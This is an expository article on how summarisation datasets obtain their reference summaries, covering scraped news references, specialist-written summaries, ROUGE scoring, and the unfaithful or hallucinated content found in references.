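# Unfaithful summaries in summarisation benchmarks, and the alternatives of filtering and hiring writers

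## How a summarisation dataset is built and used to score models

Automatic summarisation is the use of computers to shorten a text while keeping its most important information. Research on it goes back to the 1950s. Since the 2010s, most of the research has relied on datasets that pair each source document with a reference summary (also called the gold summary or just the reference), which the dataset supplies as the answer. Researchers use these pairs to train models and then to score their output. Most datasets take their references from text written for other purposes, and many of these references contain statements that the source document does not support. Dataset makers disagree over how much this matters and over what to use instead.

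XSum, a popular dataset of BBC news, is a simple example of how a summarisation dataset is built. For *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) collected 226,711 archived articles from 2010 to 2017. BBC articles often opened with a one-sentence introduction that had its own label in the web page's code, so a program could extract it and store it as the reference. The rest of the article became the source document. In the paper's example pair, the reference is a sentence about a light aircraft that killed a man and a child during an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The document starts with "the incident" and the name of the beach, because the sentence that explained the incident was removed to become the reference. Narayan and colleagues then randomly split the pairs into 90% for training, 5% for validation (checking a model during development)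 and 5% for the final test.

### Training on the reference

A summarisation model of the usual kind learns from such pairs one word at a time. At each position in the reference, the model receives the source document together with the reference's earlier words, and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the word which actually comes next gets a higher probability. For a document D and a reference with the words w₁ to wₙ, the quantity to maximise is

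log p(w₁ | D) + log p(w₂ | D, w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | D, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole reference. Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization*, describe this as the common set-up for systems that write summaries in their own words.

Every word of the reference counts in that sum, whether or not the document supports it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) reproduce an XSum pair whose reference refers to "the 2016 London mayoral election", although the article never mentions 2016. Training on this pair raises the probabilities of "2016" and "London" in the same way. They therefore remark that the method "does not necessarily reward models for being faithful".

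Since GPT-3, large language models have been able to summarise on instruction, with a few example pairs or none, as Zhang and colleagues recount. Researchers still collect pairs and train models on them. For example, *Less is More* (2026) introduces PMC-Large, a set of 1.88 million scientific articles with their abstracts, and uses parts of it to train models.

### Scoring against the reference

The other use of a reference is as a yardstick. Human judges are slow. Lin, in *ROUGE*, estimated in 2004 that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, the field's main competition at the time, would take more than 3,000 hours of work. Lin's substitute was a family of scores that count the words or word sequences a summary shares with a reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words; the general name for a run of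 n words is an n-gram. Lin defined these two scores as recall alone, but papers now usually report F1, which combines recall with precision:

precision = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the model's summary

recall = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "the council closed the old bridge on Monday" and the model writes "the town closed the bridge". The reference has eight words and seven pairs of neighbouring words, and the model's summary has five words and four pairs. They share four words ("the" twice, "closed" and "bridge") but only one pair, "closed the".

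| Score | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 0.62 |
| ROUGE-2 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/7 = 0.14 | 0.18 |

Most papers multiply these figures by 100. Writing "town" for "council" lost the model one word match and two possible pair matches, though few readers would object to the change. ROUGE can also miss a change in word order that reverses the meaning. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The summaries "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares one word pair with the reference. A third version, ROUGE-L, measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. It gives the first summary 0.75 and the second 0.50.

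Lin designed the package to accept several references for one document, because a document can have several good summaries. Most datasets supply one. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much results depend on which reference is used. They used SummEval, a set of 100 news articles with eleven human summaries each, and scored every human summary against the other ten. The average ROUGE-L was about 28 out of 100, so a low score is normal even for a competent human writer. They also drew one reference per article at random, ranked twenty systems by their scores, and repeated the draw 100 times. The rank correlation between pairs of these rankings (1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones) averaged between 0.51 and 0.63 for the three versions of ROUGE above, which makes a single-reference ranking weak evidence that one model is better than another. ROUGE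 still appeared in 79% of the summarisation papers they surveyed from three conferences in 2023 and 2024.

None of these formulas uses the source document. Adding "on Monday" would therefore have raised a model's score even if the article about the bridge had never given the day.

### Faithful, factual and hallucinated

A summary is faithful if it contains only what the source document states or implies, and factual if what it contains is true. It can be one without the other. Suppose the source document is a newspaper report that reads, "The council closed the old bridge after engineers found cracks in two piers." The summary "Cracks in two piers have shut the old bridge" is faithful. If the newspaper miscounted and three piers were cracked, the summary would still be faithful but not factual.

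Maynez and colleagues call any stretch of a summary that the document does not support a hallucination, and they distinguish two types by where the material comes from:

- An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents what is in the document: "Engineers closed the old bridge after the council found cracks."
- An extrinsic hallucination adds what the document neither states nor implies: "The council closed the old bridge, built in 1932."

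If the bridge dates from 1932, the extrinsic example is factual but still unfaithful. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count as hallucinations. The boundary is not always obvious. Maynez and colleagues count "President Obama" as an intrinsic hallucination when the article mentions both Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, even though the phrase would be true. Using these definitions, their annotators found hallucinations in 76.9% of 500 sampled XSum references.

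Researchers disagree about whether adding true information that is not in the source is a fault. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues saw no consensus and took the view that a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is better and correct. *HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark of model errors, adopts their two categories, intrinsic and extrinsic, but counts every unfaithful statement in a summary as hallucinated, even if it is correct. The terms have changed meaning outside summarisation. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) applies them to whole benchmarks. It classes those with answers based on retrieved documents as intrinsic, and tests such as PreciseWikiQA, which asks factual questions, as extrinsic.

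Checking faithfulness by hand requires reading the source document, so researchers often use an entailment model instead. The model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers use the source document as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and take the probability of entailment as a faithfulness score, which requires no reference summary. Maynez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between this score and their annotators' judgements of faithfulness, which is far too weak to replace a human reader but better than the ROUGE versions they tried, all of which were below 0.20.

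Length explains part of the weakness, because entailment models are commonly trained on pairs of single sentences. In an example from *SummaC* (2021), a model given a whole document and a whole summary put the probability of entailment at 0.91, although the document did not support the summary's last sentence. Comparing the texts sentence by sentence exposed the error. Maynez and colleagues point out that a poor summary can also easily score high, since any document entails its own first sentence. They therefore advise using entailment scores alongside ROUGE rather than in its place.

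### Copied words and new ones

Copying is the safest route to a faithful summary. An extractive summary consists of sentences or phrases copied from the document, while an abstractive one puts the content in new words. The usual measure of the difference is the share of new n-grams:

share of new n-grams = n-grams in the summary that do not occur in the document ÷ all n-grams in the summary

Narayan and colleagues reported that 36% of the single words and 83% of the word pairs in XSum's references did not appear in the article, compared with 17% and 54% for references from CNN's news site. They had chosen the BBC's introductory sentences as references because a program that copied the opening of the article did well on the existing news datasets. Copying the first three sentences of a CNN article scored 29 on ROUGE-1, while copying the first sentence of an XSum article, after the introductory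 sentence was removed, scored 16.

But the measure does not distinguish paraphrases from additions. In the bridge example, "shut" and "1932" both count as new words, though only "shut" is faithful to the document. A dataset can therefore look highly abstractive partly because its reference summaries contain information that is not in their documents.

### Where references come from

*The State and Fate of Summarization Datasets* (Dahan and Stanovsky, 2024) gives the fullest count of how dataset makers obtain their references, covering 133 datasets in 104 languages from 2005 to 2024. Dahan and Stanovsky sort references by why they were first written. Natural references are summaries that people wrote for their own readers, such as the highlights beside a news article or the chapter summaries in a study guide. Distant references are existing texts, such as headlines and video descriptions,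 that nobody wrote as a summary of the document but that the dataset treats as one. Dedicated references were written specifically for a dataset, most by people and some by models.

Distant references are the most common, at 43% of the datasets. Only 35 datasets, about a quarter, have dedicated ones. The 43% depends on some debatable classifications. Dahan and Stanovsky class the abstracts of scientific papers as distant, whereas Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *SQuALITY*, list them among naturally occurring summaries. Many scientists would probably agree that an abstract is a summary of its paper. Reclassifying the abstracts would shrink the distant category but would not change the number of dedicated datasets.

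About half of the datasets draw on news, which is plentiful online and already comes with headlines, subheadings and highlights. Datasets whose references people wrote by hand are on average less than a tenth the size of those that a program collected, and the gap can be much wider. SQuALITY, for which Wang and colleagues hired writers to read and summarise short stories, has 2,000 summaries of 100 stories, while XSum has about 204,000 article-summary pairs for training alone. Until models could summarise without much training, a dataset of SQuALITY's size was of little use for teaching one from scratch, which did much to keep scraping attractive.

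A dataset maker today has five options for reference summaries. The cheapest is to apply a fixed extraction rule, such as "take the first sentence", to news or other everyday text. The second is to collect summaries that specialists have already written, such as scientific abstracts and the summaries of government reports. The third is to start from scraped pairs of documents and summaries and filter out or repair the unfaithful ones. The fourth is to pay people to read the documents and write new summaries. The fifth and newest is to have a model write the references, or to do without references and judge each summary directly against its document.

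Supporters of these approaches disagree about how common unfaithful references are, and how serious they are given that many of the unsupported details are true. They also disagree about how far training on such references teaches a model to invent details, and how far scoring against them rewards it for doing so. Finally, they disagree about whether paying people to write summaries is still worth the price, now that readers often rate models' summaries as highly as those written by people.

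## Extracting summaries from news and other everyday text

Extraction became the standard way to build summarisation datasets in the 2010s, when training neural models required far more examples than anyone had paid people to write. The Document Understanding Conference (DUC) had supplied summaries carefully written by people, including four short ones for each of 500 news articles in its 2004 competition. But *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) notes that the 2003 and 2004 collections, with only 624 and 500 pairs, are too small to train a large network. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2019), in *What is this Article about?*, the journal version of the XSum paper, attribute the small size to the effort and cost of writing several references for each article.

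Researchers could avoid the cost of hiring writers by using a program to collect headlines, highlights and opening sentences from news sites by the hundred thousand. Wang and colleagues spent about $6 per summary on SQuALITY. At that price, the roughly one million references in XL-Sum, a dataset of BBC news, would have cost about $6 million. News articles are quicker to read than SQuALITY's short stories, so the actual cost would have been lower, but the researchers would also have had to find writers in 44 languages.

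The researchers who built these datasets did not regard scraped text as second-rate. Narayan and colleagues point out that the BBC's introductory sentences are professionally written, usually by the article's author. In *Newsroom*, Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) describe their references as written "for common readers, and with the explicit purpose of summarization".

Early results were encouraging. Rush, Chopra and Weston (2015), in *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization*, trained a network on about 4 million headlines, none of them written for this purpose. A similar attempt in 2000 had used 25,000. They tuned the network on DUC's 2003 data and tested it on the summaries that people had written for the 2004 competition. It scored 28.2 on ROUGE-1 recall, beating the competition winner's 25.1, while the human summaries scored 29.2 against one another. These scores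 are weak evidence of faithfulness, however. Given a sentence in which the White House warned Iran of possible sanctions, an untuned version of the model wrote that Iran had given the warning.

Six datasets cover the main extraction rules:

| Dataset | Reference | Source document | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | Headline | First sentence of the article | About 4 million |
| CNN/DailyMail | Bullet-point highlights, joined together | Article | 311,672 |
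| XSum | Opening sentence | Rest of the article | 226,711 |
| XL-Sum | Bold opening paragraph | Rest of the article | 1,005,292 |
| Newsroom | Description in the web page's code | Article | 1,321,995 |
| Reddit TL;DR | The author's own short version | Rest of the post | 3,848,330 |

### Headlines and highlights

Gigaword is an archive of about 9.5 million news articles from various news services. Rush and colleagues paired each headline with the article's first sentence, so the inputs averaged 31 words and the references 8. They knew that many of these pairs were "spurious", and threw out a training pair if the headline and sentence shared no content words, or if the headline contained a byline, editing marks, a question mark or a colon. These filters and some smaller exclusions removed more than half of the archive.

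The filters could not solve a more basic problem, which is that the headline writer had the whole article to draw on while the model gets one sentence of it. In one of Rush and colleagues' examples, the sentence reports an explosion that killed two American soldiers in Iraq, and the headline adds a death toll for December, presumably from further down the article. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* reports that giving the model the second sentence as well raised ROUGE-1 slightly, from 35.0 to 35.7, which hints that such cases were not unusual. Adding more sentences lowered the score, so simply giving the model more of the article did not solve the problem.

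Scraping also left text in Gigaword's reference summaries that doesn't summarise the article. One headline that Rush and colleagues print beside their model's output ends with "by julie bradford". Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021), in *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, found another that ends with a reporter's name, and a report of a rugby match between the United States and Uruguay whose reference reads "London testing, please ignore." A model could not derive that sentence from a report on the match. Tejaswin and colleagues trace each dataset's faults to the way its makers collected it.

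CNN/DailyMail started out as a test of reading comprehension. CNN and the Daily Mail both print a few bullet points with their articles to summarise parts of the story. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) collected about 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, and turned the bullets into fill-in-the-blank questions by removing one name at a time. To make sure that a model could answer only by reading the article, they dropped any question whose answer did not appear there and replaced names with arbitrary codes. With the real names, a model could have used patterns in the Daily Mail's coverage to complete "Could Saccharin help beat X?" with "cancer" without reading the story.

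A year later, *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* described a small change to Hermann and colleagues' script. The changed script restored all of an article's bullets in their original order and treated them as one summary, with an average of 53 words for a 766-word article. These summaries were attractive because they were longer than the single-sentence references in Gigaword and DUC. For their questions, Hermann and colleagues had built a check that the names in the bullets occur in the article. The description of the change doesn't mention this check, and it probably wasn't applied to the summaries.

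The rule leaves the article whole, and the bullets tend to reuse its wording, so the source text supports the references better in CNN/DailyMail than in Gigaword. The dataset's weaknesses come more from the purpose of highlights. In *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022) argue that news sites use highlights and introductions to attract readers, sometimes by exaggerating, and that a model trained on them learns "pitch generation" instead of summarisation. One of their examples is a Daily Mail article about the star of *The Bachelorette*, who is engaged and considering a move to Hollywood. The whole reference is "Bachelorette spoiler alert", which is hard to call false but tells the reader almost nothing. The article text in this pair starts with a byline and two time stamps, and Wang and colleagues report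 that some of the dataset's references contain leftover web-page code and links to other stories.

### Opening sentences

Narayan and colleagues wanted to avoid headlines, which are written to get people to read the story. They describe the BBC's introductory sentence as very different from a headline and say it draws on information from several parts of the article. To test how much rewriting it involved, they had a program compare the reference with the article and pick the most similar sentence. The program scored 30 on ROUGE-1, compared with 50 when it could pick several sentences from a CNN article to match the highlights. They concluded that a model would not score well on XSum by copying, though unsupported details in the references also lower this score, just as they raise the share of new n-grams.

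The journal version gives the reason for such details, though it presents it as a strength. Readers see the introductory sentence, often in bold, before the rest of the article. A journalist who has just given someone's full name, the name of the event and the city has no reason to repeat them, so the second sentence can start with a surname. Readers of the BBC's page see both sentences, but the extraction rule removes the first, so the article the model receives may lack these details.

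An XSum pair that Guo and colleagues reproduce shows what is lost. The reference reports a cyclist's victory. The remaining text gives the result, some earlier results and the runners-up, but assumes that the reader already knows who won what, and where. Compared piece by piece, they look like this:

| Detail in the reference | Support in the remaining text |
|---|---|
| First name, Katie | None |
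| Surname, Archibald | Stated |
| British | Implied: the text calls her Scottish |
| Olympic champion | Stated: she won team gold in Rio |
| Won gold | Implied: she "dominated", and others came second and third |
| The race was the omnium | None: the text has only "the event" |
| European Track Championships | None |
| Second title in two nights | Implied: she had won another title 24 hours earlier |
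| In Paris | None |

Four of the nine details have no support in the remaining text. All four are extrinsic hallucinations, as Maynez and colleagues use the term. They do not contradict the text and are very probably true, and anyone who compared the reference with the original web page would have found nothing wrong with it. But a careful writer who had only the remaining text could not have written the reference without knowing or guessing which championships these were.

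How much information goes missing depends on how much the article repeats. In the light aircraft example, the rest of the article mentions the deaths of a man and a girl, the emergency landing and a beach near Lisbon, so almost nothing in the reference is missing from it. Short reports, such as the three-sentence cycling text, have less room for this kind of repetition.

XL-Sum applies much the same idea to the BBC's services around the world. Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2021), in *XL-Sum*, chose the bold paragraph near the top of each article because the first line often held the author's name or the date of the last update. Their program accepted a paragraph as the reference if it met these conditions:

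- It was one of the first two paragraphs.
- Bold text and links made up at least 95% of it.
- The remaining text, including picture captions, was at least twice as long.

This produced 301,444 pairs in English and smaller sets in other languages, down to 1,101 in Scottish Gaelic. The count of 44 languages includes Serbian twice, once for each alphabet. More than two-thirds of the languages have fewer than 15,000 training pairs, and many of them had no public summarisation dataset before.

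No other approach has come close to that reach, which is the best argument for extraction. Dahan and Stanovsky found that 81 of the 104 languages in their survey appear only in multilingual datasets, but they also cite an audit in which nearly all the Telugu pairs in XL-Sum and a similar dataset were rated poor. XL-Sum is still in use, and *Optimizing Abstractive Summarization With Fine-Tuned PEGASUS* (2026) calls it "a reliable tool for creating and refining abstractive summarization models".

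Using the bold paragraph instead of the first sentence removed some stray bylines but did not fix the missing introductions. In one example from Hasan and colleagues, the reference names "President-elect Joe Biden", but the article never uses his first name. In another, the reference spells out NHS and the article does not. Most of the unsupported material they found consisted of first names, job titles and the long forms of acronyms. They consider it understandable, because professional writers use what they know about the world.

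Some losses are more serious. Guo and colleagues reproduce an XL-Sum pair whose reference says that 30 jobs are at risk at two First Milk creameries, in Pembrokeshire and the Lake District. The remaining text starts with bosses defending "the move". It says that 10 posts will go in Haverfordwest and 20 at a plant in Cumbria, so a model can add up the jobs and, if its training covered British geography, roughly place the sites. But the text never names the company or mentions milk, so a reader could not tell from it what the business makes.

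The rule also depends on the BBC using bold paragraphs consistently, and it does not. Hasan and colleagues' annotators reported that in opinion pieces and blog posts, the bold paragraph often failed to convey the main story. The reference summaries for these articles can therefore miss the main point, even if the articles support every detail in them.

### Page descriptions and forum posts

Newsroom leaves the article whole and takes its reference summary from the page's code. Most news pages include a short description there, which search engines and social networks display under the link. Grusky and colleagues crawled more than 100 million archived pages from 38 publishers, dating from 1998 to 2017. They removed pairs in which the description was a copy of part of the article, such as its first paragraph, since software had probably generated it. They used many publishers to get a variety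 of summaries, since some publishers' descriptions mostly quote the article, while BuzzFeed's often use words that do not appear in it.

Since the description is separate from the visible text, removing it takes no evidence away. But it carries other risks because it has to attract people who have not opened the article and make sense to them. The need to make sense encourages the writer to supply full names and context even when the article doesn't. Dahan and Stanovsky do not accept Grusky and colleagues' claim that these descriptions were meant as summaries, and class them with headlines as distant references.

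News pages also change after publication, and the description may not change with them. For example, an article with a corrected death toll could still have a description that gives the old one. This is one of the few ways scraping can create a contradiction rather than an unsupported detail. To avoid it, Grusky and colleagues kept only the earliest archived version of each article.

Reddit, a discussion site, is a source of summaries outside news. People who write long posts there often add a one-line version marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". The TensorFlow dataset catalogue lists 3,848,330 such posts, with an average of 270 words in the post and 28 in the summary. The same person writes the post and its summary, which should help, but people don't always use the TL;DR to summarise. According to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, some use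 it to ask a question, request help or pass judgement. A judgement that appears only in the TL;DR has no support in the rest of the post.

*Domain Specific Fine-tuning of Denoising Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Natural Language Summarization* (2022) describes errors in the original code for finding TL;DRs in posts. To catch different spellings, the code looked for "tl" and "dr" with up to three characters between them, so it could match a phrase like "abruptly dropped" and treat the text after it as a summary. It also made assumptions about where in the post the TL;DR would be, and when these were wrong, it could label the entire post as the summary. The paper's revised code allows at most one character between "tl" and "dr" and accepts a TL;DR anywhere in the post, which also increased the number of usable post-summary pairs.

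A forum with stricter rules gives better material. *Abstractive Summarization of Reddit Posts with Multi-level Memory Networks* (2018) uses only TIFU, a section of Reddit where people describe their own mishaps. Every post must end with a TL;DR that describes the mishap and its consequences. This rule is close to a written instruction to summarise, and volunteer moderators enforce it by removing posts that break it, at no cost to researchers. However, the data covers only one kind of story. *Not too long do read* (2025), on one-sentence summaries of scientific papers, credits the Reddit data with showing that models could learn from social media to write very short summaries, but considers the posts too informal and noisy to be of much direct use for science.

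### Copyright and lists of links

Scraped text is cheap to collect, but somebody else usually owns it. Wang and colleagues report that many researchers and organisations will not host or distribute CNN/DailyMail, although it is one of the most popular summarisation datasets. According to Dahan and Stanovsky, both it and XSum are now considered "legally questionable". Owners can also withdraw datasets they released themselves, as the New York Times did with a corpus containing several hundred thousand summaries by library scientists. Licences vary among the datasets that remain available. *LR-Sum* (2022), which introduces a news dataset for less-resourced languages, describes XL-Sum's licence as more restrictive than its own.

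Many dataset makers have responded by publishing a list of web addresses instead of the text, or a program that downloads the pages and applies the extraction rule, so that each user has to rebuild the dataset. Hermann and colleagues released code for rebuilding theirs as early as 2015. Dahan and Stanovsky see a trend towards sharing datasets this way, which they think may be due to growing legal concerns, but they doubt that it solves the legal problem.

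It also creates a scientific problem. Publishers edit and delete pages, so two groups that rebuild a dataset in different years may train and test on different texts under the same name. Wang and colleagues call this a serious obstacle to reproducing results. It can also affect faithfulness, because someone who downloads a live page today may get a revised article with its old summary. Newsroom's list avoids most of these problems by linking to fixed copies in the Internet Archive, a public library of old web pages. Wang and colleagues avoided them altogether by using stories from Project Gutenberg, a collection of free books, because they could legally distribute those stories with the new summaries.

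## Using summaries that specialists already write

Scientists write abstracts, government researchers summarise bills, and doctors summarise hospital stays as part of their normal work. These writers know the subject and have often written the document as well. Their readers may rely on the summary because they have no time to read the document, so a mistake matters more than it would in the description under a news link. The documents are also longer and harder than news articles, so people have more reason to want them summarised. A dataset maker can collect these summaries without hiring anyone to write them.

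The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a website about large US civil rights lawsuits, takes particular care over its summaries. *Multi-LexSum* (Shen, Lo and colleagues, 2022) turns them into a dataset. A lawyer or law student starts from the court's list of filings in a case and selects about eight documents that cover the main events. The writer then summarises the case using a checklist of facts to include, such as the filing date, the judge's name and the remedy the plaintiffs want. A more experienced colleague checks and corrects the draft. Most summaries take one to four hours, and a very complex case can take ten or more. At the usual rate, the dataset's roughly 4,500 cases would take 4,500 to 18,000 hours of trained legal work, which hardly any research group could afford to commission.

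Shen and colleagues expect this process to reduce the number of unsupported facts. The second lawyer's review is a better reason to trust the summaries than the word overlap that Shen and colleagues also cite. In their long summaries, 94% of the words occur in the filings, compared with 67% for XSum and its articles. But an average case has more than 75,000 words of filings and an XSum article has about 450, so any given word is far more likely to appear in the filings by chance.

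### The main datasets

*A Discourse-Aware Attention Model for Abstractive Summarization of Long Documents* (2018) introduced two large collections of scientific papers, arXiv and PubMed, at a time when the other large datasets consisted of short documents. Researchers have since built similar datasets from patents, bills, government reports and lawsuits:

| Dataset | Source document | Reference | Documents | Average words (document / reference) |
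|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Scientific paper | Authors' abstract | 215,913 | 6,030 / 273 |
| PubMed | Biomedical paper | Authors' abstract | 133,215 | 3,049 / 202 |
| SciTLDR | Scientific paper | One sentence by an author or a student | 3,229 | 5,848 / 22 |
| BigPatent | Description of the invention | Patent's abstract | 1,341,362 | 3,573 / 117 |
| BillSum | US or California bill | Summary by the legislature's staff | 23,455 | 1,813 / 208 |
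| GovReport | Report to the US Congress | Summary published with the report | 19,466 | 9,409 / 553 |
| Multi-LexSum | Filings in a lawsuit | Long summary by a lawyer or law student | 4,534 cases | 75,543 / 647 |

SciTLDR differs from the other datasets because its references are only one sentence long and only some of them already existed. Cachola, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *TLDR*, collected 5,400 of these summaries, covering 3,200 papers from OpenReview, a site where conferences publish submissions and their reviews. Authors had written some of the summaries, and students prepared the others for the dataset.

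*BillSum* (Kornilova and Eidelman, 2019) uses 22,218 bills from the US Congress and 1,237 from California. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for members of Congress, summarises every federal bill, and California's Legislative Counsel wrote the state's summaries. Kornilova and Eidelman kept only bills of 5,000 to 20,000 characters, about a fifth of the federal total. The CRS summary of a very short bill often repeats most of the bill's text, so the summary is a poor example of summarising.

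The GovReport dataset combines 7,238 reports from the Congressional Research Service (CRS) with 12,228 from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. In *Efficient Attentions for Long Document Summarization*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2021) note that the GAO's experts usually write their summaries in a fixed order, giving the reason for the study, then its findings and, in 29% of cases, its recommendations. All but three of the summaries include the findings.

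Sharma, Li and Wang (2019) built BigPatent because they wanted documents that a model had to read to the end. In CNN/DailyMail, about half of a summary's content words appear in the first quarter of the article and only 10% in the last. In BigPatent, these words are spread almost evenly, with slightly more in the first quarter. But Huang and colleagues found a weakness when they counted where each of a summary's word pairs first appears. Only about 10% of the pairs in BigPatent first appear in the second half of the document, compared with more than 18% in GovReport. Both results make sense if patents repeat their key terms throughout. A model could then stop halfway through a patent and miss little of the abstract's vocabulary, so GovReport is the better test of reading a whole document.

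Copyright is less of an obstacle than it is with news. BigPatent's text has a Creative Commons licence, which lets others redistribute it, and *Less is More* restricted PMC-Large to articles with similar licences. But Wang and colleagues mention a dataset of journal papers whose makers had each user scrape the text again instead of releasing it.

### Fields without summaries

Wang and colleagues have two objections to this approach. The first is that dataset makers are limited to fields where summaries already exist. A million patent summaries are little help to a researcher who wants to summarise short stories, which is partly why Wang and colleagues commissioned the SQuALITY summaries.

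Even the fields where specialists write summaries have gaps. Most US state legislatures do not publish summaries of their bills. Shen and colleagues warn that the Clearinghouse is more likely to cover cases that the plaintiffs win, because these last longer and attract more attention. Dahan and Stanovsky found that scientific datasets are still mostly in English. Legal datasets cover more languages. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025), one dataset of European Union laws covers all 24 official EU languages, although it has only 391 pairs in Irish and 1,505 in French, the largest set.

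One reply is that a model can be trained in a field that has summaries and then used in one that doesn't. Kornilova and Eidelman designed BillSum to test this, and found that models trained on federal bills could also summarise California's. That is useful for other states, but bills from two legislatures are more alike than documents from two different fields.

### Checking technical summaries

The other objection, from Wang and colleagues, is that a model's technical summaries are hard to evaluate, because automatic scores are unreliable and people without training in the field cannot judge the summaries reliably.

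An experiment by Shen and colleagues supports the first part of this argument. They gave two of the Clearinghouse's writers a tool based on BART, a summarisation model that is very weak by today's standards. The writers selected relevant passages from the filings, the model turned them into paragraphs, and the writers corrected the result. Measured against the corrected versions, the drafts scored 45.6 on ROUGE-1 and 30.0 on ROUGE-2, about as well as BART did on the dataset's own test. These scores were probably higher than usual for drafts of this quality, since each reference was an edited copy of the draft. The writers rated the drafts 0.43 on a scale from 0 (completely unusable) to 3 (perfect), largely because key facts were wrong or missing. The 40 cases took them 180 hours, or 4.5 hours each, which is no faster than writing a typical summary from scratch.

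The evidence on non-specialist raters is more mixed. Huang and colleagues had two fluent English speakers look for errors in summaries of 50 government reports and 50 biomedical papers. Both had long experience of this kind of work, but the paper does not describe them as specialists in either field. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was between 0.53 and 0.60, which is too low to rely on their judgement of a single sentence. They could still detect large differences between models. On the biomedical papers, they found invented content in 20.1% of the sentences from a model that read only the first 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and in 3.5% from one that read up to 10,240. Automatic measures of faithfulness did not correlate well with these judgements. The best of the three tested had a correlation of −0.23 with the number of errors in the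 government summaries and −0.32 in the biomedical ones, where a perfect measure would reach −1.

Hiring specialists as raters is expensive, and specialists do not always want a summary to be faithful. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), the specialists valued expert judgement on controversial topics even without a citation. They also thought that a summary should not repeat a source's mistakes. Both preferences are sensible in medicine, but correcting a source makes a summary more factual and less faithful. To measure faithfulness, researchers would have to tell specialists to ignore some of what they know.

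Another option is to use plain-language summaries, which more people can read, but the rater still has to compare them with a technical document. An entailment model cannot easily replace the rater in this comparison. *Faithful by Design* (2026) evaluated clinical trial summaries that models had written for several audiences, and found that unsupported claims were the most common fault. The correlation between the entailment score and human ratings for this fault was effectively zero (−0.058). The paper's explanation is that a claim can be consistent with the source without being supported by it.

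Large language models are the most promising checkers, but recent results vary a lot. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, had a model split hospital summaries into single facts and look for each one in the patient's notes. They report strong agreement between the model and clinicians who checked a sample of its decisions, though they did not measure how well clinicians agree with one another. Long scientific papers were harder to check. *Less is More* tried to check 10,000 abstracts with FineSurE, a method in which a language model looks for errors sentence by sentence, and got usable output for only 5,775. FineSurE's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with G-Eval's, but both methods used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may explain some of the agreement. Neither agreed at all with SummaC, an entailment-based score.

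*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) measured the error rate of five language models that judged one sentence at a time. On a benchmark that includes summaries of scientific papers and government reports, the most accurate model disagreed with a human annotator on about 13% of the sentences, and the least accurate on about 28%. The government summaries average 15 sentences, so if mistakes were independent, the most accurate model would judge every sentence in a summary of that length correctly only about 12% of the time. The five models were small open models, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the best models of 2026 should do better.

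The human labels in such benchmarks have errors too. Zhang and colleagues found that 7% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful contained a sentence that all five models classified as unfaithful. They reviewed ten of these sentences and judged five to be unfaithful. People seem to label a long summary faithful if most of it is right.

### Information missing from the document

A specialist's knowledge makes the summary good but is also a source of unfaithful content. The specialist may draw on laws, earlier tests or conversations that are not in the document the dataset pairs with the summary.

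Scientific abstracts can misrepresent their papers, although they should be the safest case because the same people write both. For the abstracts that FineSurE could process, *Less is More* reports an average faithfulness score of 0.85, where the score is the share of sentences in which FineSurE finds no error. A tenth of the abstracts scored below 0.67, which means FineSurE flagged about a third of their sentences or more. Some of these flags are probably mistakes. But medical researchers have documented real discrepancies between abstracts and papers since the 1990s, including numbers that do not match, omitted harms, and "spin", which presents the findings more favourably than the results justify.

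PubMed and PMC-Large both leave out the papers' figures and tables, which may add to the problem. If a result appears only in a table and the abstract, the reference summary contains a number that the model cannot find in its source document. XSum has the same problem because its documents are missing their introductory sentences.

Bills often depend on text they don't contain. Kornilova and Eidelman give the example of a bill that inserts a phrase about the consent of state governors into a paragraph of the Endangered Species Act. The bill does not reproduce the paragraph, so nobody can tell from the bill alone what the governors would be consenting to. A CRS analyst can look up the Act and explain the change. Readers need this explanation, but it counts as an extrinsic hallucination when a model is given only the bill.

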